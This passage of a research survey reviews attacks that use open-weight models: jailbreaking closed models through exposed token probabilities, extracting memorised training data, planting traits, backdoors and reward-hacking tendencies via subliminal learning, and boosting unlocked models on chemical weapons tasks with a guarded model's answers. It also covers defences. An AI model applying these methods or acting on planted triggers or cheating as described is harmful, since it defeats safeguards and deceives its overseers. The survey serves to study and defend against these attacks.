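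Later methods relax the requirement that the models share a vocabulary. Chawla and colleagues turn the small model's 50 most likely tokens into text and look up the same text in the other model's vocabulary. About 12% of tokens have no single match between model families, and the method drops them. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) makes models predict single bytes, which gives them all the same vocabulary, and uses this to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from a different developer. Both projects aimed to make models safer or more useful, but the same arithmetic works equally well for making them less safe.

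For a closed model, the harder problem is getting the probabilities. Some services have disclosed the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues used a pair of small Llama 2 models to improve GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events, with only the top five probabilities at each step. Zhao and colleagues thought their attack would also work on closed models that disclose some probabilities, but did not test this.

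Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, came closest to testing it. Their attack replaces the weak-to-strong attack's pair of small models with a small add-on network, which reads the target's probabilities and outputs a correction for each token. They trained the network on 100 harmful questions with answers. Like the weak-to-strong attack, theirs mostly changes a few critical positions, typically the beginnings of sentences.

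Google's Gemini 2.5 models returned the five most likely next tokens. Wang and colleagues found that, for several models that would have refused to write a harmful answer, each next token of that answer was still among the top five more than 85% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack raised average harmfulness from 1.02 to 4.19 out of 5. A stricter score, which rewards useful detail and agreed better with human raters, rose from 0.06 to 3.19. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 1.74 on the stricter score, perhaps because it stores less knowledge. The add-on network produced gibberish by itself, so the harmful knowledge must have come from the target model.

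This shows that five probabilities can be enough to jailbreak a closed model, but not that a corrupted copy can do it. Wang and colleagues trained the add-on for Gemini on Gemini's own probabilities, which required a separate request for every token of the training answers. When they trained an add-on on one open model and moved it to a sibling, it lost much of its effect. On AdvBench, an add-on trained on Llama 3 8B scored 4.09 for harmfulness on that model. One trained on the three-billion-parameter sibling scored 1.98 on the 8B model, not far above the 1.40 that the 8B model scored with no attack. A service can block this kind of attack by withholding token probabilities.

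Wang and colleagues also retested the older methods. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, using a pair of one-billion-parameter models, scored only 2.38 on Llama 3 8B. Emulated disalignment scored 4.10 on the same model and 4.28 on a version with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. The circuit breakers probably failed because the harmful text came from the base model, which didn't have them.

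### Why not just unlock the large model?

An attacker who has the large model's weights could unlock it directly. Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model as big as Llama 2 70B takes far more computing than running it, whereas unlocking a small model takes little. This argument is weaker now that direction removal can unlock many models without any training. Steering also requires extra computing for every answer, while unlocking only has to be done once. On Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues measured 1.39 seconds for the weak-to-strong attack and 0.70 seconds for a fine-tuned model.

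Steering still has some advantages. One pair of small models can steer every large model with the same vocabulary, including models released later, and the attacker can adjust the strength of the steering for each request. Steering also leaves the large model's weights unchanged, which avoids the damage that careless fine-tuning can do. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with direct fine-tuning on three 13-billion-parameter models and two sets of requests, and the steered model's answers scored as more harmful in five of the six comparisons.

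Steering doesn't retrain the large model, so it might also work on models whose developers have made the weights hard to retrain. A defence would have to change what the large model is likely to write at each step. Zhao and colleagues tried a simple version, training Llama 2 13B to make 200 harmful answers less likely, but this lowered their attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

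## What can an open copy reveal about a closed model's training data?

Some attackers want a model's training data more than its help. An author may suspect a company of using her books, a competitor may want the examples that made a model good at mathematics, and a thief may be looking for personal details included by accident. Companies mostly keep this data secret, but models memorise some of it. If an open model and a closed one were trained on the same text, anything an attacker extracts from the open one may also be in the closed one.

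### How much models memorise

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a training passage x extractably memorised if someone with no access to the training data can write a prompt p such that

Gen(p) = x

where Gen(p) is the text the model generates from p. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared word for word in the data. To choose that length, they looked at news articles newer than the data, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled the number.

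Researchers had nine open models with public training data generate a billion tokens each. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised text, and larger models generally produced more of it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that models generally memorise more of the sequences that occur more often in their training data.

### Why chat training hides the text

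A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it will readily complete a passage it has memorised when given the start. Chat training teaches the model to answer a user instead, and safety training may teach it to refuse to recite the passage, but neither necessarily removes the passage from the weights.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking the model behind ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly sometimes made it break off and write ordinary internet text, as a base model would. The model had previously seemed to have memorised almost nothing, but in this state it emitted training text 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. With $200 of queries, the team recovered more than ten thousand passages of training text, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of public web data. The method didn't work on any other commercial model they tried.

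Llama 3.1 405B offers a more direct comparison, because Meta published its weights from before and after chat training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, measured how much of a book each version could reproduce from plot summaries alone. They sampled 100 answers for each summary and computed

coverage = (words of the book inside a matching run of 5 or more words) / (all words in the book)

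after discarding anything that the summary had already supplied. Coverage reached 92% for the base model and was between 10.5% and 24.5% for the chat model. When the team fine-tuned the chat model on novels by Haruki Murakami, coverage rose again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Five words is a low threshold. When the team fine-tuned three other models on Murakami and tested them on other authors, about three-quarters of the covered words came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from runs of 50 or more. Still, models reproduced some books in long stretches. Runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

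### Fine-tuning that brings the text back

Training on Murakami's novels alone led the model to reproduce passages from books by more than 30 other writers. To test whether it had simply learned a more literary style, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other sets of training text. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories in the same format produced almost no long passages. The team concluded that fine-tuning on text the model has probably seen before reactivates its recall of other text from the same stage of training, though they ran this comparison on only one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

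An attacker doesn't always need open weights for this. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's paid services, though Google's output filter blocked some of the text Gemini recited.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chat and safety training. One of them fine-tunes the model to continue text as a base model does. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from closed models.

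Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tried to improve on that attack by looking for a signal that comes just before a model recites. They measured the entropy of its prediction at each token,

H = −Σ p(u) log p(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when the model has no clear favourite for the next token. In Llama 2 70B, it stayed high for several tokens before the model began to recite. The team therefore adapted GCG, the search that Zou and colleagues built for jailbreaks, to find short strings that keep entropy high. For chat models, they first fine-tuned the model on questions paired with the wrong answers, which weakens its chat behaviour.

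The table shows how many of 500 attempts on each chat model produced a memorised 50-token passage. The last column allows up to ten tokens to differ.

| Chat model | Earlier fine-tuning attack, exact | New attack, exact | New attack, near-exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

On Llama 2, most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model produced exact passages 2.4% of the time when given random strings and 3.0% of the time when given the optimised strings, a difference of three answers in 500. Without the fine-tuning, the optimised strings produced exact passages only 1.2% of the time.

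The same search extracted exact passages from the base version of Llama 2 70B 22.2% of the time, so the modified chat model still failed to reproduce much of what the base model did. An attacker would do better to use the base model if the developer has published it. The search also requires the model's weights, and Ko and colleagues left closed models to future work.

### Examples from the later stages of training

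A competitor would probably care less about novels than about the examples a developer collects to teach a base model mathematics, reasoning or good behaviour. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered such examples without changing the weights.

The method relies on chat models' template, which uses special markers to show who is speaking. Developers usually introduce these markers only in the later stages of training. If the prompt contains only the start of the template, up to the marker for the user's turn, the model writes the user's message itself, and the result often closely resembles a training example.

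Barbero and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 13B, whose developer publishes its training data. One output had the same maths problem and answer as a training example but different wrong options. A character-by-character comparison scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99. They estimate that comparing characters misses at least nine-tenths of what their method extracts. Comparing meaning could overcount, since a new maths question may happen to resemble one of the 939,000 examples in the training set.

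The usefulness of the extracted text is easier to establish. The team trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with the same model trained on the originals. Both models scored 61% on MMLU. The model trained on extracted examples scored higher on school mathematics (78% against 74%) but clearly lower on following instructions (50% against 66%).

They also recovered exact questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to reproduce the questions. This surprised them, and they don't know what causes it.

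The method doesn't work directly on closed models, because the service adds the template itself and puts whatever a customer types inside the user's turn, after the marker. An attacker would have to make ordinary text function as a marker, which Barbero and colleagues consider difficult but not necessarily impossible. However, if a company trains an open model on the same examples as its closed one, an attacker can get them from the open model.

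### Does the text carry over to the closed model?

An attacker can draw that conclusion about a particular passage only if she knows that it was in the open model's training data and that the company also used it to train the closed model. The closed model must also have memorised the passage to reproduce it.

When an open model reproduces a long passage exactly, that is good evidence, but not proof, that it trained on the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that could still complete some passages after researchers removed those passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch.

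Evidence that open and closed models memorise the same things comes mainly from models with no known relationship. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 and the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared them. The three models nearly always reproduced the same books well, with a correlation of at least 0.90 for each pair, and largely reproduced the same words within them. A book's fame explains part of this overlap. The models tended to reproduce more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70), so a bestseller list would also be a fair guide to what a closed model has memorised.

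In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) chose mostly books that the open model Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, then tried to extract them from four closed models. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less.

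A low figure doesn't mean the model hasn't memorised the book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which partly explains its 4.0%. Ahmed and colleagues also weren't testing how good a guide Llama was, so their results don't show whether they would have extracted less text from equally famous books that Llama hadn't memorised.

Different model families may not memorise the same obscure text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family memorised a consistent set of examples, while three different families, Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, had no memorised examples in common. This seems to contradict the close agreement on books. A likely explanation is that popular books appear so often in web data that every large model memorises them, while a model's design determines which of the rarer text it memorises. If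 so, a sibling would be most useful for obscure text, which is also the text most likely to be private. However, all three families are open, and a closed model may differ from its open sibling in design as well as in data.

The obvious test is to recover obscure passages from an open model and look for them in a closed model from the same company. No published study appears to have done this, although suitable models exist. VentureBeat (2025) reported in August that Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, had retrained the smaller gpt-oss model to continue text like a base model. His version reproduced three of the six book excerpts he tried. He doesn't seem to have checked whether GPT-5 could reproduce them too, and a match would be weak evidence of shared training data if the books were well known.

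### Reading gpt-oss to learn about GPT-5

The closest thing to such a test came in September 2025, when a researcher outside OpenAI examined the gpt-oss weights the company had released. The researcher did not modify the weights, so this was not an attack with a corrupted copy.

OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share a public vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, which includes long Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) used this vocabulary to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training data was junk. But developers build a vocabulary from strings that are common in a sample of text, and OpenAI could have filtered out the junk before training the models.

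The weights offer a clue about that. A model stores a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the size of an embedding e is

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

Training often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that the training data doesn't push back up. In gpt-oss, about 936 tokens had embeddings with a norm of around 2, and they probably never appeared in its training data. Some of the junk phrases had embeddings with norms above 200, not far below those of common English words such as "code", which suggested that the phrases had appeared in training.

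The researcher then took about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and asked the gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate each one four times. A model receives a token as a number rather than as characters, so it should be unable to translate a token that never appeared in its training data. Claude, which doesn't use OpenAI's vocabulary, translated all the phrases correctly, so they weren't inherently hard to translate.

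Of the 49 phrases in the published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and failed on 19 every time. At least one of the two open gpt-oss models was right at least half the time on 16 of the 18 phrases that GPT-5 always translated correctly, but on only 5 of the 19 that it never did. The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained both model families on phrases from adult websites.

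That conclusion is sound only if it refers to the phrases and not to the websites. Phrases that the models recognised tended to get more search results on GitHub (a correlation of 0.45). GitHub is a site for sharing code, but it also hosts lists of banned strings for content moderation. GPT-5 may have learned some of the phrases from these lists rather than from the websites.

Readers of the analysis also objected that several things affect an embedding's size, and that the argument from weight decay assumes details of OpenAI's training that may be wrong. These objections weaken the case for choosing those 50 tokens, but not the result of the translation test, which doesn't depend on how they were chosen.

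The open weights shortened the search, but anyone could have done it without gpt-oss by asking GPT-5 to translate all of the roughly 1,600 long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. The method can't recover a document or a private record, because it works only on strings common enough to have their own token.

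## Can a corrupted copy pass its faults to a sibling through harmless-looking data?

A corrupted copy can also write training data. Companies increasingly train their models on text from other models, and they can filter out anything openly harmful. But in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Subliminal learning might let someone with a corrupted copy change the original without access to its weights, by getting its owner to train it on harmless-looking data.

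### Owls and numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. One copy of a model, the teacher, receives a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love a certain animal, such as owls. It then continues lists of random numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining answers and never sees the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

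Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5 7B it appeared for only four animals. Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). The model named owls 1.1% of the time before training and 30.7% afterwards, though the results varied widely between runs. On Llama 3.1 8B the figure rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, but preferences for four other animals hardly transferred.

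Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student through numbers, code or written-out reasoning. When Liu and colleagues tried this with numbers, 29.55% of the Qwen student's answers were misaligned, up from zero, but the Llama student's rate stayed below 1%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a control in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among all the teacher's answers. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, although the student still trained on the same numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference also failed to pass when teacher and student came from different models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

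### Why kinship matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive a formula for a simple case. The teacher is the shared model plus a small vector Δ, which shifts its internal activity towards the trait. The student starts without the vector and learns one of its own from the teacher's outputs. Its first step is approximately

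step ≈ η F Δ

where η is the step size and F is a matrix that measures how strongly a shift in each direction changes the model's predictions on the training text. Because of how F is built, Δ · FΔ can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The choice of text changes F but not this fact.

The result assumes that the teacher and student share a starting model, that the difference between them is small, and that the student takes a small training step toward matching the teacher's outputs. It doesn't guarantee that the student changes enough to name owls. The step can also point mostly in the wrong direction. For example, if a trait has two equal parts and one affects the numbers a hundred times more than the other, the student at first learns that part and almost none of the other.

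Further training can recover the rest. Chen and colleagues found that when the student saw the teacher's full probabilities for each token, it needed only a few hundred examples to copy Δ almost perfectly. When it saw only the text, tens of thousands of examples were still far too few. Text shows only one randomly chosen token at each position, and the resulting noise hides the parts of Δ that barely affect the numbers.

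The theorem implies that an attacker should use a teacher with the same starting weights as the target, which an open-weight release makes possible. If a company fine-tunes Llama 3 on data that it buys or downloads, anyone can plant a trait in another copy of Llama 3 and use that copy to generate data for the company to find. A closed model is less exposed unless its developer has also released the weights it started from. The theorem doesn't cover siblings that share only training data or a teacher, which may be all that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 have in common.

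### Do the starting weights have to match?

Tang and colleagues tested this on small Pythia and OLMo models, with 160 million to one billion parameters. They trained many students on number sequences and counted those that ended with a stronger preference than every control student. The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. "Starting weights" here means the random numbers a model has when its training begins, so two models can share them and still differ considerably once trained.

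| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
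| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but without them the effect is usually tiny. Exceptions include a rise of 61 points between two Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

Larger models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on numbers generated by teachers from their own and other families, giving each student the quarter of the data expected to affect it most. Students named owls at most 2.1% of the time when the teacher came from another family, compared with 7% to 29% when it was the same model. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when teacher and student came from different families, but reached 45% when both were the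 same Qwen model.

A model can pass preferences to a different model more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 such pairs. But those probabilities include the ones the teacher assigns to animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. In one pair of Pythia models, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed those names from the training signal.

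### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about how numbers carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as something like a random network. On this view, a preference for owls changes the numbers in an arbitrary way, and only a model with nearly the same internal structure can recover that preference from the numbers. This would explain why shuffling them destroys the effect.

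Shuffling doesn't always destroy the effect. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random to make new sequences, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. In some models, then, part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. That fits another proposal, token entanglement, in which making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely.

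A third account, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that an instruction such as "love owls" acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns this vector. Traits that such a vector can induce strongly also pass strongly to students. This account explains simple preferences well, but Dubiński and colleagues found traits it doesn't fully explain.

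### Abilities, backdoors and cheating

Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer unrelated questions. Training a student on 11,000 of those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The best single vector they could find raised accuracy only to 48.8%. It failed completely on counts higher than those in its training examples, while the student still got 11.1% of them right. The same kind of training did not improve a student from another model family, Nemotron.

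Another experiment tested whether the student could learn an ability it lacked altogether, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The best student explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. In two repeats with other networks, the formula beat the students on average. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to learn this ability. From text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about their content.

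A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which makes it hard to find in testing. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences and probabilities answered in French 23.5% of the time for women's names and never for men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that can be won only by hacking, such as by overwriting the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the planted trait.

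### How much data does an attack need?

The victim has to train on the attacker's data, and the amount needed varies enormously.

| Trait | What the student trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Animal preference, as a single vector (Chen and colleagues) | Numbers with full probabilities | A few hundred sequences |
| Cat preference, smallest adapters (Feng and colleagues) | Numbers | 10,000 sequences |
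| Cat preference, full fine-tuning (Feng and colleagues) | Numbers | 500,000 sequences; 25,800 were too few |
| French backdoor (Dubiński and colleagues) | Numbers with probabilities | 90,000 sequences |
| French backdoor (Dubiński and colleagues) | Numbers | 4.5 million sequences |

An attacker who publishes a dataset usually supplies only text, so the larger figures apply to her. She could supply probabilities if the company distilled her model directly. Even with 4.5 million sequences, the backdoor appeared in at most 17% of answers to the trigger. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) reported that about 250 number sequences were enough to transmit flattery. But they used GPT-2, a very small and old model, and scored its answers by their similarity to other sentences, so the figure is a poor guide to modern models.

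The figures for cat preference come from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026). The paper also settles a dispute over whether the effect depends on LoRA, which trains small added weights called adapters. Nief and colleagues had found no effect under full fine-tuning and called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. With 25,800 sequences, Feng and colleagues also found almost none. A fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible adapter. With 500,000 different sequences, however, full fine-tuning also passed on a strong preference. Adding new examples was much more effective than repeating a small dataset. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little freedom to memorise each sequence has to find a simple change that accounts for them all, and that the teacher's trait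 is such a change.

Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can depend on the system prompt. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one Qwen student's answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. A company that changed its system prompt after training might therefore weaken an attack by accident.

The students in these experiments trained only on the teacher's data. A company would probably mix in other data, and the studies don't show how much would be enough to remove the effect.

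### A test of the attack

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested a more realistic attack. They weakened a teacher's safety training, told it to assume a social stereotype, and had it write stories and code. A keyword filter and a judge model removed anything that referred to the stereotyped group. They then trained students on either up to 3,700 of the filtered stories or the filtered code.

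To measure bias, the team asked questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so that "unknown" is always correct, and computed

bias = s × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where s measures how strongly the model's answers lean towards the stereotype. Averaged over four stereotypes, the stories raised this score by 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5. These are the highest scores reached during training, so they somewhat flatter the attack. Biased maths solutions had no meaningful effect, perhaps because they leave the teacher little choice of wording.

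Here too, the attack worked better when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. Data from a Mistral teacher raised Mistral's bias about three times as much as data from a Llama teacher did, and Llama's data slightly lowered OLMo's bias. The attack also worked far better for common stereotypes than for their opposites. The share of biased free-form answers rose by 61.6 percentage points when the teacher's bias was that poor people are lazy, but by only 4.6 when it was that they are diligent. The attack may therefore work mostly by strengthening associations that the student already has.

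The stories may have contained some clues. Feng and colleagues describe a similar experiment with ordinary written answers, in which later researchers found subtle traces of the trait that human readers and judge models could often identify. Such traces would help an attack work across model families, but a careful reader could also notice them.

These are all laboratory demonstrations, and none of the papers reports a real attack of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in commercial training.

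### Detecting and removing a hidden trait

Filters that look for harmful or suspicious content do little, because the data in these experiments had already passed them. Cho and colleagues instead tested whether a suspected bias makes a dataset more likely. For each example, they computed

w = log p(answer | prompt, bias) − log p(answer | prompt)

and compared the average with the averages for 20 neutral statements used in place of the bias. This flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. The defender has to guess the bias beforehand and needs a model from the same family as the one that wrote the data. An attacker can use a similar score to choose her most potent examples. Dubiński and colleagues did so for their backdoor, keeping only the half of the sequences most characteristic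 of the teacher.

Evidence conflicts on whether rewriting the data removes the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed it, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which it survived.

Filtering the training data does not help when the teacher supervises the student directly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own training text, while a misaligned teacher only scored each token by the probability it would have given that token. The students still became misaligned, more so than students trained on text the teacher wrote. A company that distils a model this way has to vet the teacher as well as the data. Choosing a teacher from a model family unrelated to the student's also lowers the risk.

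During training, Liu and colleagues' defence measures how far the student has drifted towards a specified trait and penalises it for leaving a narrow band. On Qwen, this cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% and owl preference from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. In the animal tests on Llama, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Feng and colleagues found that standard penalties for moving away from the original weights made subliminal learning stronger, so general penalties can't replace one aimed at the trait.

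The defender often won't know which trait to look for. In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, proposed a method for this case, called STIFLE. The defender fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills for each task change them in different ways. STIFLE estimates the trait's direction as

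û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change to the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ suppresses directions in which they vary a lot.

The defender can then exaggerate the change along û to see what the trait is, or subtract the change to remove it. Egan and colleagues tried this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5 7B. Exaggerating the change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, and subtracting it removed the preference without harming task performance.

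STIFLE returns a direction whether or not a trait is present, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and a company may have bought only one. Egan and colleagues have not tested it on backdoors, which might stay hidden even in an exaggerated model if nobody supplies the trigger.

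## Can harmless answers from a guarded model make an unlocked one more dangerous?

In subliminal learning, data from a corrupted copy changes the original. An attacker can also send data from a guarded model to her own unlocked one, which will attempt any task but may lack the skill to do it well. The best guarded models have that skill but refuse harmful requests. If she can combine a guarded model's ability with the unlocked model's compliance, she doesn't need a jailbreak.

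### Splitting a task between two models

Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult part to a guarded model and the harmful part to a weaker open one. One experiment aimed to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, which was not told about the flaw, wrote a sound program, and Llama 2 70B then edited the flaw in. GPT-4 judged that 43% of the results both worked and had the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama alone succeeded about 3% of the time, even when it did the two steps separately, so splitting the task helped little without the stronger model.

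Claude wrote only ordinary, secure code, so better safety training would not have prevented this. But the attacker needs the guarded model again for every new task, and the company could close her account. She would be better off if her own model could gain some of the guarded model's ability.

### Training on permitted answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a guarded model's harmless answers can make an unlocked model more dangerous. They asked a guarded model harmless questions from a field close to a dangerous one, then fine-tuned an unlocked open model on the answers. They call this an elicitation attack. The guarded model answers only questions it is meant to answer, and the attacker no longer needs the guarded model after the training.

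The guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments. The open models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all with their refusal directions already removed. The team tested them on eight chemical weapons tasks that Anthropic had earlier used to test its own safeguards. They also removed from the training data anything that a model rated as possibly useful for such weapons. A real attacker would have no reason to do that, but it meant any improvement had to come from harmless material.

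An unlocked model might also improve just from further training, or from training on more text about the subject. The team ran two baselines to check this, with roughly similar amounts of text. In one, the open model trained on questions and answers it had generated itself. In the other, it trained on free textbooks of school to undergraduate level.

### Performance gap recovered

To measure the improvement, Kaunismaa and colleagues computed the performance gap recovered:

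PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is a score on a task, W is the weak model before fine-tuning, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model. The strong model's score came from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the guarded version would have refused the tasks.

Suppose the unlocked open model scores 2.0, the strong model scores 4.0, and the open model scores 2.8 after training. Training closed 0.8 points of the 2.0-point gap, so the performance gap recovered is 0.8 / 2.0, or 40%. A negative figure means training made the open model worse, and a figure above 100% means it overtook the strong model.

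The paper's main results average this percentage over the tasks with equal weight, so a task with a small gap can have a large influence. If a second task had scores of 3.0, 3.5 and 3.4 for the weak, strong and trained models, its performance gap recovered would be 80%. The average over the two tasks would then be 60%, although training had closed only 1.2 of the total 2.5 points (48%) between the weak and strong models. To limit this problem, the team left out any task where the gap was too small to distinguish reliably from noise.

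### How much of the gap closed

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four open models, recovered the least, 24.7%. The two baselines produced small gains or losses. On Llama 3.3 70B, the textbooks lowered performance by 4.6% of the gap. Rewriting them as questions and answers, to match the format of Claude's data, made no significant difference. But the textbooks were fairly elementary, so more advanced public material might still have helped.

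Scores on some tasks kept improving as the data grew to 10,000 examples, while scores on others levelled off at about 500. In this early experiment, the team did not control the length of the answers, and longer answers tend to score higher.

The choice of guarded model made a larger difference. The team repeated the attack with successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each new release in a family made the same Llama model more capable. Llama recovered 71.1% of the gap with answers from Claude 4 Opus and 38.8% with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one task, Llama scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself.

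The 71.1% is still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't mean that open models were catching up with the frontier. In the invented example, suppose answers from a newer guarded model raise the open model's score to 3.4. That closes 70% of the gap to the old strong model, but only 40% of the gap to the newer one if the newer one scores 5.5. The attacker's model stays behind, but its absolute ability rises with each release. If models become seriously dangerous at some level of ability, an improved open model could pass that level some time after the guarded ones do.

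All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Open models have since become much stronger, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would gain as much from a current guarded model.

### How good is the measurement?

Nobody carried out the instructions that the models wrote, so the results depend on how well a judge can assess written instructions. Anthropic's earlier tests used a rubric that counted the expected technical terms in an answer, but an answer can contain all of them and still put the steps in an impossible order. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore developed an "anchored comparison". A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the answer with several reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and deducts more for serious mistakes than for trivial ones.

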